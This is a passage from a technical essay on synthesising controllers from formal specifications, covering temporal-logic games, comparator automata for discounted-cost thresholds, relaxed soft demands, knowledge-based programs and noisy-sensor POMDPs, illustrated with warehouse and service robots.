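A quantilizer doesn't need a list of harms, but its guarantee weakens as good plans become rarer. If users can list their constraints, software can search for a controller that provably meets them, or prove that none exists. Computer scientists call this synthesis.

### The controller as a constraint solver

Constraint solvers usually work offline. A timetabling program, for example, takes a fixed list of classes and rooms and returns one solution. Mackworth and Zhang (2003), in *A Formal Approach to Agent Design*, point out that a robot can't work this way because what it senses next depends on what it has just done. They model the controller, its body and the environment as three dynamical systems (systems whose states change over time according to fixed rules), with the outputs of one used as inputs to another. Their modelling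 language, constraint nets, handles both continuous quantities and discrete events. An output may depend only on inputs received so far, and a solution is a history of values over time instead of a single answer.

Their simplest example is a thermostat, which has to solve the constraint that the room temperature T equals the desired temperature D. The room heats at rate k when the furnace is on and cools at rate m when the furnace is off. The controller switches the furnace on when T is more than C below D, and off when T is more than C above D. The specification is ◇□(|T − D| < ε), meaning that the temperature eventually comes within ε of the target and stays there. The controller meets this specification if C is smaller than ε.

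Suppose D is 20 degrees, C is 0.5, ε is 1, and the room heats at 0.1 degrees a minute and cools at 0.05. A room that starts at 15 degrees reaches 19 after 40 minutes and then stays within a degree of the target. The proof uses the distance from 20 degrees as a Lyapunov function, since this distance shrinks by at least 0.05 degrees a minute whenever the temperature is outside the band from 19.5 to 20.5. If someone opens a window in winter and the furnace can't keep up, the assumed heating rate is wrong and the proof no longer applies.

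This thermostat is a satisficing controller because any temperature in the band is good enough. Mackworth and Zhang's specification language can also express requirements such as never hitting an obstacle or responding within five seconds. It can't express a requirement to minimise total energy use over a run, which is the kind of goal an optimiser has.

Larger controllers have several layers. Each layer receives constraints from the layer above, solves them, and passes simpler constraints to the layer below. Mackworth and Zhang used this design for robots that play soccer, including one that had to keep finding and kicking the ball while staying on the field and avoiding obstacles. They say that such a robot is guaranteed to meet its specification if the designer has modelled the robot and the ball adequately. Software could check controllers in finite models with discrete time, but it could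 feasibly construct them only in some cases, such as a simple goal-scoring robot.

### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis automates the construction of a controller from a specification written in temporal logic. It treats the task as a game between the controller and its environment, and has four steps.

The first step turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time. For the warehouse rule □(person → ○(stopped W clear)), three states are enough:

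| Current state | Aisle clear | Person there, robot stopped | Person there, robot moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | free | must stop | must stop |
| Must stop | free | must stop | failed |
| Failed | failed | failed | failed |

A run satisfies the rule if the automaton never reaches "failed".

The second step combines the automaton with a model of the warehouse. If the robot and one person can each be in 50 places, the combined game has 50 × 50 × 3 × 2 = 15,000 states, because the automaton has 3 states and it can be either player's turn. Each further rule with a three-state automaton can triple the number of states, so ten more could multiply it by 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

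The third step finds the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can always avoid failure. The software first marks every failed state. It then marks any state where the environment can move to a marked state, and any state where all of the controller's moves lead to marked states. It repeats this until nothing is left to mark. The unmarked states are the winning region, and the computation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

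The last step extracts a strategy. For a rule about what must never happen, the controller may make any move that keeps it in the winning region. As with satisficing control, the guarantee doesn't depend on how it chooses among these moves. For a rule about what must eventually happen, the controller also has to make progress, since it could otherwise stay in the winning region forever without reaching its goal. (All this assumes that the controller can see the current state of the game.)

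If the software marks the starting state, the specification is unrealisable, and the environment has a strategy that defeats every controller. For example, no controller can guarantee a delivery if a person may stand in the aisle forever. The designer can assume that the aisle becomes clear again and again, and require deliveries only if it does (□◇clear → □◇deliver). This creates a loophole, because a robot that traps someone in the aisle makes the assumption false and no longer has to deliver anything.

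### The cost of temporal logic

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. This means that the time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019), in *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a related bound on the size of the controller. If any controller satisfies a formula φ, then one exists with at most

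((2^(s + log₂ m))!)²

states, where s is the number of subformulas in φ and m is the number of operators. The formula □(request → ○serve) has six subformulas and four operators once "if … then" is written with "not" and "or", so the bound is (256!)², which has more than 1,000 digits. But a controller with a single state, which serves at every step, satisfies the formula. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of a typical specification.

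Engineers also use fragments of LTL that need less computation. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) names two of them as the major success stories of reactive synthesis. One is LTLf, which describes tasks that end, such as delivering a parcel. LTLf synthesis is still very hard in the worst case, but its automata are much easier to construct. The other is GR(1), whose formulas, like the delivery rule above, require the controller to keep doing certain things if certain things keep happening in the environment. Solving a GR(1) game takes time polynomial in the number of its states.

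Synthesis tools are still improving. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) reports better results than four leading tools on 3,380 LTLf problems. For full LTL, *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) builds only part of the game and uses machine learning to choose which part to explore next. It solved significantly more problems from the field's annual competition than its rivals, and much faster.

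AI models can also write the controller directly. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), large reasoning models write a controller in a hardware description language, and a model checker (a program that tests a controller against a formula) returns a counterexample if the controller is wrong. The paper reports that this method outperforms dedicated synthesis tools on problems from the 2025 competition, which has 1,586 specifications. The guarantee comes from the model checker, so it doesn't depend on how the AI model found the controller. The checker has to be set up carefully, though, because a system that gets stuck can satisfy a formula trivially, by having no complete run that could violate it. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) describes a safeguard against such systems.

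### Turning a threshold into an automaton

An LTL formula can't directly express a limit on a total such as cost. Bansal and colleagues add such limits to games in which each move has a whole-number cost. The cost of a play is the discounted sum

w₀ + w₁/d + w₂/d² + …,

where w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on are the costs of successive moves and d > 1 is the discount factor. (Many authors instead multiply by a factor γ below 1, which is 1/d.) In the satisficing problem, the controller has to keep this sum at or below a threshold v against any opponent.

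Their method uses a comparator automaton, which reads the costs one at a time and determines whether the sum meets the threshold. Suppose d is 2, every cost is −1, 0 or 1, and the sum must be at most 0. The automaton keeps track of a "gap", which starts at 0 and changes with each cost w by the rule

gap → 2 · gap + w.

The gap is the sum so far, measured in units of the latest cost's weight. In these units, the next cost counts for ½, the one after it for ¼, and so on, so all future costs together can change the total by at most 1. If the gap reaches 2 or more, the final sum will be above 0 whatever happens. If it falls to −1 or less, the final sum can't exceed 0. The automaton therefore needs only four states:

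| Current state | Cost −1 | Cost 0 | Cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | very good | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | bad | bad |
| Very good | very good | very good | very good |
| Bad | bad | bad | bad |

The costs 1, −1, −1, 0 take the automaton from state 0 to state 1, keep it there for two steps and then take it to "bad". The sum so far is 1 − ½ − ¼ = ¼, and all later costs together can reduce it by at most ⅛. The costs 0, −1 take the automaton to "very good". Even if every later cost is 1, the sum is −½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 0, which meets the threshold.

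The software then combines the automaton with the game, as it would for an LTL rule, and finds a strategy that never reaches "bad". Suppose the warehouse robot chooses an aisle on each lap. The long aisle always keeps it on schedule (0). The short aisle puts it a minute ahead (−1) if the aisle is clear, or a minute behind (1) if it is crowded. From state 1, the long aisle leads to "bad", and so does the short one if it is crowded, so the robot cannot guarantee that it will avoid "bad" from there. It must therefore take the long aisle whenever it is in state 0.

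If the robot gains a minute on its first lap, it enters "very good" and may use either aisle forever. It could be a minute late on every later lap and still meet the threshold, because a discount factor of 2 makes the first lap count as much as all later laps together. A warehouse manager would rarely want the first lap to count that much.

### The comparison with an optimiser

Bansal and colleagues compare their method with value iteration, which finds the lowest enforceable cost by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation, with the controller minimising and the opponent maximising. Each round extends the horizon by one move and shrinks the remaining error by a factor of d.

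Value iteration needs many rounds because two different plays can have almost the same cost. For d = 2, the bound on how close two candidate costs can be is about 2 to the power −4|V|, where |V| is the number of states in the game. The error has to become smaller than this before the optimum is certain. Bansal and colleagues prove that a number of rounds proportional to |V| is enough for any whole-number d. They also construct games that need this many, in which one loop looks best over short horizons but a different loop is better over long ones.

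The comparator method takes time proportional to (|V| + |E|) · μ · n, where μ is the largest cost of a single move and n is the length of the threshold written in base d. For fixed μ and n, this is linear in the size of the game. Value iteration takes time proportional to |V| · |E| if each arithmetic operation counts as one step, and to |V|² · |E| if longer numbers take longer to process. The comparator method is more sensitive to large costs because its time grows in proportion to μ, while value iteration's grows with the logarithm of μ.

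Bansal and colleagues then tested both methods on 291 games built by adding random costs to LTLf benchmarks. The discount factor was 2 and the threshold was 3. Value iteration solved only games with fewer than 200 states, while the comparator method solved games with more than 50,000. They also tried stopping value iteration as soon as it could answer the threshold question. This worked well when the threshold was far from the optimum, but the running time rose sharply when the two were close. The user doesn't know the optimum in advance, so the running time is hard to predict.

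However, the 2021 experiment didn't include strategy iteration, which is a stronger baseline than value iteration. Strategy iteration starts with any strategy, works out the best reply to it, switches to better moves and repeats. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) describes it as remarkably efficient in practice.

The theoretical gap has also narrowed. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, prove that an optimiser can solve these games exactly, using a number of operations polynomial in the game's size, whatever the costs and the discount factor. Their algorithm keeps a strategy for the controller, which gives an upper limit on the optimal cost, and one for the opponent, which gives a lower limit. Each round at least halves the largest distance between the limits.

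| Method | What it finds | Time | Discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | lowest cost | at least \|V\| rounds in the worst case, up to a constant factor | any |
| Lu and colleagues | lowest cost | polynomial in the size of the game | any |
| Comparator | whether the threshold is achievable | linear in the size of the game, for fixed μ and n | whole numbers |

Knowing the optimal cost also settles every threshold question, since the controller can keep the cost at or below v exactly when the optimum is at most v. Optimisation and satisficing therefore both have efficient exact algorithms for these games. The comparator method still has the better bound for a single threshold, partly because it computes less. Finding the optimum can require about 4|V| binary digits when d = 2, while the answer to a threshold question is a single bit.

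### Combining a threshold with temporal goals

The two designs differ more when the controller must also satisfy an LTL formula. *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two states, a good one with a positive reward and a bad one with a negative reward. The controller can move freely between them, and the formula requires it to visit the bad state infinitely often. To maximise its reward, it would have to stay in the good state forever, which violates the formula.

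Restricting the optimiser to strategies that satisfy the formula doesn't help, because none of them is the best. Suppose the rewards are 1 and −1, the discount factor is 2 and the controller starts in the good state. Staying there forever would earn 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. A controller that visits the bad state at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on (counting from 0) earns about 1.998, and visiting it less often earns more. The total can get arbitrarily close to 2 but never reach it. A satisficer with any threshold below 2 therefore has a strategy, while an optimiser can find one only if it also accepts a total slightly below 2.

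The problem arises because the controller can always postpone a visit it must eventually make. Constraints on what must never happen don't cause this problem. The software can compute the winning region for such a constraint, delete every move that leaves the region, and let an optimiser choose among the rest. For a rule like "never enter an occupied aisle", an optimiser can therefore have the same hard guarantee as a satisficer.

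The two kinds of demand are also technically hard to combine, because most methods analyse a system's structure with automata and its costs with numerical calculations (Bansal, 2020, *Automata-Based Quantitative Reasoning*). A comparator turns the threshold into an automaton, which the software can combine with the automaton for the formula. The result is a parity game, in which every state has a number and the controller wins if, say, the largest number that keeps recurring is even. The size of this game is proportional to the sizes of the original game and of both automata.

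The controller that wins this game satisfies the formula and meets the threshold on every run. Lu and colleagues' theorem also covers games about long-run averages, and a standard reduction turns parity games into such games, so solving the parity game takes polynomial time too. The doubly exponential running time comes from constructing the automaton for the formula.

### Discount factors between 1 and 2

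The comparator method works only when the discount factor d is a whole number. Every gap is then a whole number too, and only finitely many lie between "very good" and "bad". With d = 1.5, the costs 1, −1, 0, 0, 0 produce gaps of 1, 0.5, 0.75, 1.125 and 1.6875. Longer sequences produce ever finer fractions, and no finite automaton can track them all.

*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes a related open question. Given two numbers a and b, a fractional discount and a target t, can an algorithm always determine whether some infinite sequence of a's and b's has a discounted sum of exactly t? Exact targets are easier to handle if the player trying to hit them has finite memory. *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) proves that the problem then reduces to one about what must never happen.

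Fractional discount factors matter for robots. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a robot collects groceries in a shop while keeping its distance from a person. With a whole-number discount factor of 2 or more, the robot takes the nearest reward and lets the person trap it. To avoid this, it has to give more weight to the future, which requires a discount factor closer to 1.

For discount factors of the form 1 + 2⁻ᵏ, such as 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, the automaton rounds each gap down to a multiple of a small fraction, which leaves finitely many states. The goal in this version is a discounted reward of at least v, so rounding down is the cautious choice because the calculated reward is never above the true one. It falls short of the true reward by less than d · ε, where the designer chooses ε.

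The method is therefore sound, because any strategy it finds satisfies the formula and earns at least v. But it is incomplete, because it can miss a strategy that exists. Suppose d is 1.5, ε is 0.5 and the threshold is 0. The rewards −1, 0, 1, 0, followed by 1 forever, have a sum of about 0.037, so they meet the threshold. The gaps begin −1, −1.5, −1.25, −1.875. The automaton rounds the last of these down to −2, the level at which it rejects a sequence.

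A smaller ε reduces such errors but requires more states. A discount factor d closer to 1 also requires more states. With rewards from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.5, the automaton has 19 states for d = 1.5 and 265 for d = 1.125. If the designer has a threshold but no formula, Lu and colleagues' algorithm avoids the rounding error.

Bansal and colleagues tested the method on 20 versions of the shop, in grids of up to 10 by 10 squares. They also tested it on 7 versions of a task in which a robot picks blocks off a conveyor belt without interfering with a person. The largest game had 60,540 states before they added the comparator. They solved almost all of the problems within a limit of 750 seconds. As the discount factor approached 1, the shopping robot planned further ahead and no longer got trapped.

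The running time grew roughly in line with the size of the game and the comparator. In some large problems, constructing the combined game took about 70 percent of that time. Many robot tasks need only simple formulas that combine things to avoid with things to reach, and the final game for these formulas can be solved in linear time.

### When no controller can meet every demand

If the specification is unrealisable, the user has to relax some demands. Dimitrova and colleagues let users divide their demands into hard ones, which the controller must meet, and soft ones, which it should meet as far as possible. They call the search for the best such controller maximum realisability.

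Each soft demand in the basic version has the form □φ, meaning that φ should always hold. The controller can meet it to four degrees, each with its own score:

| What the controller guarantees | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| φ always holds | □φ | (1, 1, 1) |
| φ holds from some point on | ◇□φ | (1, 1, 0) |
| φ holds infinitely often | □◇φ | (1, 0, 0) |
| None of these | – | (0, 0, 0) |

In one example, a restaurant robot must keep serving the VIP area and should never enter the staff office. The key to the VIP area is in the office, so the robot can't meet both demands. On the soft demand, staying out of the office, a controller that fetches the key once scores (1, 1, 0), which is better than the (1, 0, 0) scored by a controller that keeps going back.

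When there are several soft demands, the method adds up their scores and compares the totals number by number from left to right. Suppose each of two tables has a soft demand that the robot respond to every request there at the next step, but the robot can't be at both tables at once. If it alternates so that each demand holds infinitely often, the total is (2, 0, 0). If it always serves one table and neglects the other, the total is (1, 1, 1). The first total is higher, so the robot alternates. Dimitrova and colleagues note that reversing the order of the numbers would make the robot favour one table, and that the right order depends on the application.

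This choice brings back the trade-offs of a utility function. For n soft demands, the method gives the three columns weights of n², n and 1, and uses a solver to maximise the weighted sum. With two tables, sharing scores 2 · 4 = 8 and favouritism scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. But the solver can't give up a hard demand for any number of soft ones, and the result still comes with a proof. Every total corresponds to a combination of LTL formulas that the controller satisfies, so the user can see exactly how fully it meets each demand. The user can also set a threshold for the total and stop the search at the first controller that reaches it.

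The solver looks for the best controller with a fixed number of states and then increases that number. In one test, a museum guide robot had to lead groups through two exhibitions in order. It was also supposed to avoid the staff office, the library and an occupied passage, but it needed a key from the office. No controller with two, four or six states met the hard demands. With eight states, the solver took 16 minutes to find one that scored 31 out of 39.

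That score means the robot meets one soft demand fully, by never using the library, and meets the other two only infinitely often. It can keep returning to the office, although one visit is enough to get the key. This controller is optimal only among those with at most eight states. A better one exists but needs more states, and the solver timed out after an hour when run with ten.

The relaxed demands also have no deadlines. A robot that enters occupied aisles a million times and then never enters one again satisfies ◇□¬occupied, and no finite record of its behaviour could prove a violation. This may be acceptable for visits to an office, but a rule that protects people should be a hard demand. If that makes the specification unrealisable, the user has to relax something else, such as the delivery target.

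## Controllers that must know before they act

The synthesis methods described so far assume that the controller can see the current state of the game. A warehouse robot often can't, because its camera may be off or a shelf may hide the person in the next aisle. It then has to keep out of occupied aisles using only what it has observed. Epistemic logic, the formal logic of knowledge, lets a designer write rules about what the robot must know before it acts. (It has no connection with the epistemic utility theory behind satisficing control.)

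A controller knows a statement if the statement is true in every situation that the controller can't tell apart from the actual one. In the logic, Kφ means that the controller knows φ. In *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications*, van der Meyden and Vardi (2013) assume perfect recall, which means that the controller can't tell two situations apart if both have produced the same sequence of observations since the start. If the robot's camera would show the same pictures whether or not someone was standing behind the shelf, the robot doesn't know that the aisle is empty, even if it is.

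The actual situation is always among those that the controller can't rule out, so whatever it knows is true. *Knowledge in multi-robot systems* (2025) lists this property, called factivity, among the standard axioms for knowledge. Factivity holds only within the world model. If the model contains no visitors, the controller "knows" that no visitor is in the aisle, even if one is.

### Three requirements about knowledge

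Designers can combine K with temporal logic to state at least three kinds of requirement:

| Requirement | Formula | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Act only if you know | □(enter → K empty) | The robot enters an aisle only if it knows that the aisle is empty. |
| Come to know | ◇(K empty ∨ K occupied) | The robot eventually finds out whether anyone is there. |
| Keep an observer from knowing | □¬K_obs medicine | Someone watching the robot never learns that it carries medicine. |

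In the last formula, K_obs depends on what the observer sees, not on what the robot sees.

The requirement to act only on knowledge closes the loophole in the earlier stopping rule, because a robot with its camera off doesn't know that the aisle is empty, so it may not enter. Since only truths can be known (factivity), the requirement also implies that the robot never enters an occupied aisle. If people can walk in later, "empty" has to mean that the aisle will stay empty until the robot leaves.

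Van der Meyden and Vardi also discuss the converse rule, □(K received → ack), which requires a program to acknowledge a message as soon as it knows that the message has arrived. A controller that acts exactly when it knows makes full use of its observations. LTL alone can't express this rule because it can't refer to a program's uncertainty.

A controller may also have to find something out because someone else needs the information. In an example from van der Meyden and Vardi, a reactor controller has to know when radiation is at a critical level so that it can tell the operator. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) studies a related goal called belief-reachability, in which the controller must at some point be in a target state and know exactly which state it is in.

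Engineers call the secrecy requirement opacity. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) considers an intruder who doesn't have the controller's program but can observe its decisions and partly infer how it works. The method tracks what the intruder could believe at each moment, which turns secrecy into a game in which certain outcomes must never occur. The algorithms are sound and complete, so they find a controller that keeps the secret whenever one exists.

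### Programs that test their own knowledge

A knowledge-based program consists of rules such as "if you know that the aisle is empty, enter; otherwise wait". Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi developed the idea in the 1990s. Before a robot can run such a program, someone has to replace each test of knowledge with an equivalent test of what the robot has observed.

What a controller knows depends on which runs are possible, which in turn depends on the controller. Van der Meyden and Vardi illustrate this with a switch that may turn itself off at any time, and an indicator light that is never lit when the switch is off but may fail to light when the switch is on. An agent that sees only the light has to know at all times whether the switch is on. If the switch starts on and the agent does nothing, the agent soon loses track of the switch's position, but if it flips the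 switch at every step, it can tell the position by counting the steps.

The circularity is harder to handle with several agents. *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2016) describes two robots, A and B, which start at positions 0 and 10 on a track and move towards each other. Neither can see the other, a move sometimes fails, and each robot's position sensor may be off by one. A has to stop as soon as it knows it has reached position 2 or beyond. B may move only while it knows it won't run into A.

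A sensor reading of 2 could mean position 1, so A keeps going, but a reading of 3 means at least position 2, so A stops. A can get as far as 4 if its sensor shows 2 when it is really at 3. B therefore knows that A never passes 4, so B can safely move to 5. If A waited for a reading of 4, it would still stop in the right region, but it could get as far as 5, and B would have to stop sooner. What B knows therefore depends on the test chosen for A.

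Some knowledge-based programs have no implementation. In another example from Huang and van der Meyden, Alice and Bob are each bringing either wine or cheese to a picnic and can't communicate. Each brings cheese if they know that there will be wine, and otherwise brings wine. No pair of controllers is consistent with this program. If a pair results in wine at the picnic, Alice and Bob both know this in advance, so both should bring cheese, and there is no wine. If a pair results in no wine, neither knows that there will be wine, so both should bring it.

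A controller implements a program if it always takes the actions selected by the program's tests of knowledge, when those tests are evaluated in the system that results from running the controller. A program can have no implementation, one or many. The implementation is unique if the agents always know the time and the tests concern only the present. Software can then build it one step at a time, by working out what each agent knows now, choosing the actions and computing which states are possible next. The picnic program fails because its test is about the future.

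### Synthesis for one controller

Van der Meyden and Vardi solve the general problem for a single controller. They represent the controller and its knowledge together as an infinite tree, in which each node stands for one possible sequence of observations. The label on a node has two parts:

- the actions that the controller may take after those observations
- a knowledge set, which lists the states that the environment might be in, with a record for each of which parts of the specification are true there

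The controller knows φ at a node if φ is true in every entry of the knowledge set there. A tree is acceptable if its labels are consistent. The first knowledge sets must include every possible starting state and record the whole specification as true. Each later set must contain exactly the states that the chosen actions can lead to and that match the new observation. The truth records must agree with the runs that continue from each node.

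They prove that a specification is realisable exactly when an acceptable tree exists. The method searches for a controller and its knowledge at the same time and then checks that they are consistent, so the circularity between them is not a problem. An automaton can do this check. If it accepts at least one tree, the standard algorithm also produces one that a finite-state controller can follow.

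For a specification of length n and an environment with N states, the time is at most about

2^(cN) · 2^(2^(cn)),

where c is a constant. Synthesis from LTL already takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula when the controller sees everything, so van der Meyden and Vardi conclude that knowledge doesn't increase the worst-case complexity.

This is true of the formula's length, but a large environment can still make the problem much harder, because a controller that can't see the state may have to track any set of possible states. In the earlier game, where the robot and one person can each be in 50 places, there are 2,500 combinations of positions. If the robot sees only its own position, there are up to 50 × 2⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, combinations of its position and the set of places where the person might be. Most of these may never arise in practice.

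Under the perfect-recall assumption, the specification concerns what a controller with a complete record of its observations would know, but the synthesised controller has finite memory and may not store that knowledge. In the switch example, a controller with a single state can flip the switch at every step but cannot count the steps. This is harmless if only the behaviour matters. If an operator needs the information, the designer can also require the controller to announce what it knows at every step. Van der Meyden and Vardi prove that any finite controller that meets this requirement stores the knowledge in its own states.

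### Several controllers with different information

No algorithm can solve the same problem for two controllers that observe different things. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved this in 1990 for specifications in LTL, and it also holds for richer languages that can express knowledge. A set of possible states is enough to summarise a single controller's uncertainty, but when there are two, the first may also have to track what the second has observed, what the second believes the first has observed, and so on without end.

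In the usual proof, the two controllers simulate a computer. Each controller must print the successive contents of the computer's memory once it receives a private start signal. The specification compares the two printouts when the controllers start at the same time or one step apart. Neither controller knows when the other started, so the only safe strategy is to print the true computation. The designer can then write a specification that is realisable exactly when the computer's program halts, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

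Restrictions on who sees what can make the problem solvable. For LTL, a hierarchy of controllers is enough, with each seeing everything the next one sees. If the specification includes knowledge, the formula's use of K must also meet extra conditions for a hierarchy to be enough. Synthesis is also possible in "broadcast" environments, where the controllers share information by broadcasting it.

Another approach is to restrict the actions. Dynamic epistemic logic describes a situation as a set of possible worlds, together with the worlds that each agent can't tell apart. It likewise describes an action as a set of possible events, which agents may or may not be able to tell apart. Carrying out an action pairs each world with every event that could happen in it, so the number of worlds can grow with every action.

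In *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber (2019) ask when an algorithm can find a strategy for reaching a goal such as "Ann knows the code and Bob doesn't". In their controller problem, a controller and its environment both see everything and take turns choosing actions, while Ann and Bob only watch. In their team problem, Ann and Bob choose the actions, using only what they know.

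| Actions allowed | Fixed plan, no opponent | Controller against an environment | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcements | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Public actions | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Private actions with conditions and effects that don't mention knowledge | decidable | decidable | undecidable, except in cases such as hierarchies |
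| Any actions | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

Problems in NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME are solvable, but the best known methods can take exponential time. A public announcement can only eliminate worlds, so a strategy never needs more announcements than there are worlds. A public action can also change facts, but it never adds worlds. Private actions can add worlds, and each layer of "knows that someone knows" in the goal adds another exponential to the time needed.

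*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settles a case that had been open for years, in which actions change no facts and their conditions may mention what an agent knows but not what it knows about anyone's knowledge. The paper proves that with two or more agents, no algorithm can decide in general whether even a fixed plan exists. The plan in the proof builds two strings of symbols out of possible worlds and then removes matching symbols from their ends, which encodes an undecidable word puzzle. The problem is decidable with one agent that always knows what it doesn't know.

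### Approximations and tools

Deciding whether a program has an implementation can be hard even when the problem is decidable. Huang and van der Meyden prove that it is NP-hard in the size of the environment for some fixed program with a single agent that remembers only its current observation.

They therefore relax the requirement that a knowledge-based program's test be true exactly when the agent knows φ, and accept any test that is true only when the agent knows φ. This satisficing version of the problem always has a solution, because a test that is never true qualifies. However, a robot that uses that test never enters an aisle.

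To find better tests, the designer puts them in order. The software works out the first one in a larger system that includes every run that could still happen. If the formula doesn't refer to ignorance, adding runs can only reduce what an agent knows, so an agent in the final system knows everything it would know in the larger one. The software then fixes that test, removes the runs it excludes and goes on to the next. If Alice comes first in the picnic example, she can't be sure that Bob will bring wine, so she brings it. Bob then knows that there will be wine and brings cheese. Huang and van der Meyden identify two approximations of this kind as the best that software can compute in polynomial time.

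Huang and van der Meyden had earlier built a synthesis tool into MCK, a model checker for the logic of knowledge (*Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, 2013). The tool stores sets of states as compact diagrams instead of long lists. They tested it on a puzzle in which children must work out from each other's answers whether their own foreheads are muddy. With ten children, MCK took 57 seconds when each child remembered only the time and its current observations, and about 21 minutes with perfect recall. A tool that listed every state took 15 minutes for seven children and more than ten hours for nine.

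In *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025) applied MCK to protocols that let a group of computers agree on a value when some of them may crash. In a textbook protocol, the computers wait for one more round than the maximum number of crashes. With three computers and up to two crashes, that means three rounds, but MCK showed that the computers know enough to decide after two. The researchers later proved the general rule by hand.

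Synthesis took under three minutes for five computers with up to two crashes, but exceeded the ten-minute limit with up to three. Some of the tests that timed out had earlier run for as long as two days without finishing. Alpturer and colleagues suggest using synthesis to find a pattern in small cases, model checking to test it on slightly larger ones, and a manual proof to cover the rest.

Checking a finished controller can also take a lot of computation. According to *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, adding knowledge with perfect recall to LTL makes model checking non-elementary in general, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. Each layer of nested knowledge can require tracking sets of the previous layer's sets. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) reduces the memory needed to a single exponential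 for a restricted language.

### Noisy sensors

Suppose a robot's sensor reports an aisle as "empty" or "occupied" and is right 90 percent of the time. Someone may still be in the aisle however many times the sensor reports "empty", so the robot never knows that the aisle is empty. A rule that requires the robot to know this before entering would therefore keep it out forever.

The designer can require a high probability instead. The usual model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the controller receives observations but can't see the state directly. As *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) explains, the controller can summarise its whole history as a belief, which gives the probability of each state.

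If the aisle is equally likely to be empty or occupied and the readings are independent, each "empty" reading multiplies the odds that it is empty by 0.9/0.1 = 9:

| "Empty" readings in a row | Odds that the aisle is empty | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 99.9% |

A robot that has to be 99 percent sure therefore waits for three "empty" readings. An "occupied" reading cancels an "empty" one, so the robot enters once "empty" readings outnumber "occupied" ones by three. In an empty aisle this takes 3.75 readings on average.

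The calculation depends heavily on the readings being independent. If there is a 5 percent chance that the sensor is stuck on "empty", no number of consecutive "empty" readings raises the probability above 94 percent.

The limit also applies to only one decision. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that if the risk in each interval between measurements is at most δ, the probability of staying safe for M intervals is at least (1 − δ)^M. To guarantee a 99 percent chance of staying safe over 100 intervals, the designer has to limit the risk in each one to about 0.01 percent.

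A probability threshold can also bring back the incentive not to look, as Barrington's risk limit did. If an aisle is occupied only once in 1,000 runs, the robot is allowed to enter before taking any readings, and readings could only keep it out. The designer can require the robot to check first, and can also require the controller to reach a minimum information gain with a stated probability. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) allows this second kind of constraint.

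Users can state whole tasks in terms of beliefs. In *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (2018), the user specifies which beliefs are safe and which are goals, and the controller must reach a goal belief through safe ones. But synthesis for POMDPs is undecidable in general, even with a single controller. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) handles some cases by sampling good decisions, learning a finite controller from them and using a model checker to prove that the controller meets the threshold. The method works only if a finite controller can reproduce the sampled decisions, but it solved problems that are difficult for existing formal tools.

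Strict knowledge remains useful in these models. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) uses the fact that, when a controller must achieve a goal again and again, whether it can succeed with probability 1 depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely each one is. If a strategy succeeds with probability 1 from every state in some set, and the controller is 95 percent sure that the current state is in that set, the strategy succeeds with probability at least 0.95.

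### The price of another reading

An expected-utility optimiser takes another reading only if the expected loss the reading avoids exceeds the loss from taking it. The expected loss avoided is called the value of information, and it is zero for a reading that couldn't change any decision. The optimiser therefore has no fixed level of certainty to reach before it acts. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) accordingly notes that maximising reward in a POMDP need not reduce uncertainty about the state.

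Suppose that entering an occupied aisle is as bad as losing 50 deliveries, taking another route is as bad as losing 2, and each reading is as bad as losing 0.1. After two "empty" readings, the expected loss from entering is 50/82, or about 0.61 deliveries. The robot could instead take one more reading and use the other route if the result is "occupied". The remaining risk of entering an occupied aisle then adds 0.06 to the expected loss and the possible detour adds 0.22, for a total of 0.28. The reading reduces the expected loss by 0.33 deliveries, which is more than the 0.1 lost by taking it, so the optimiser takes it.

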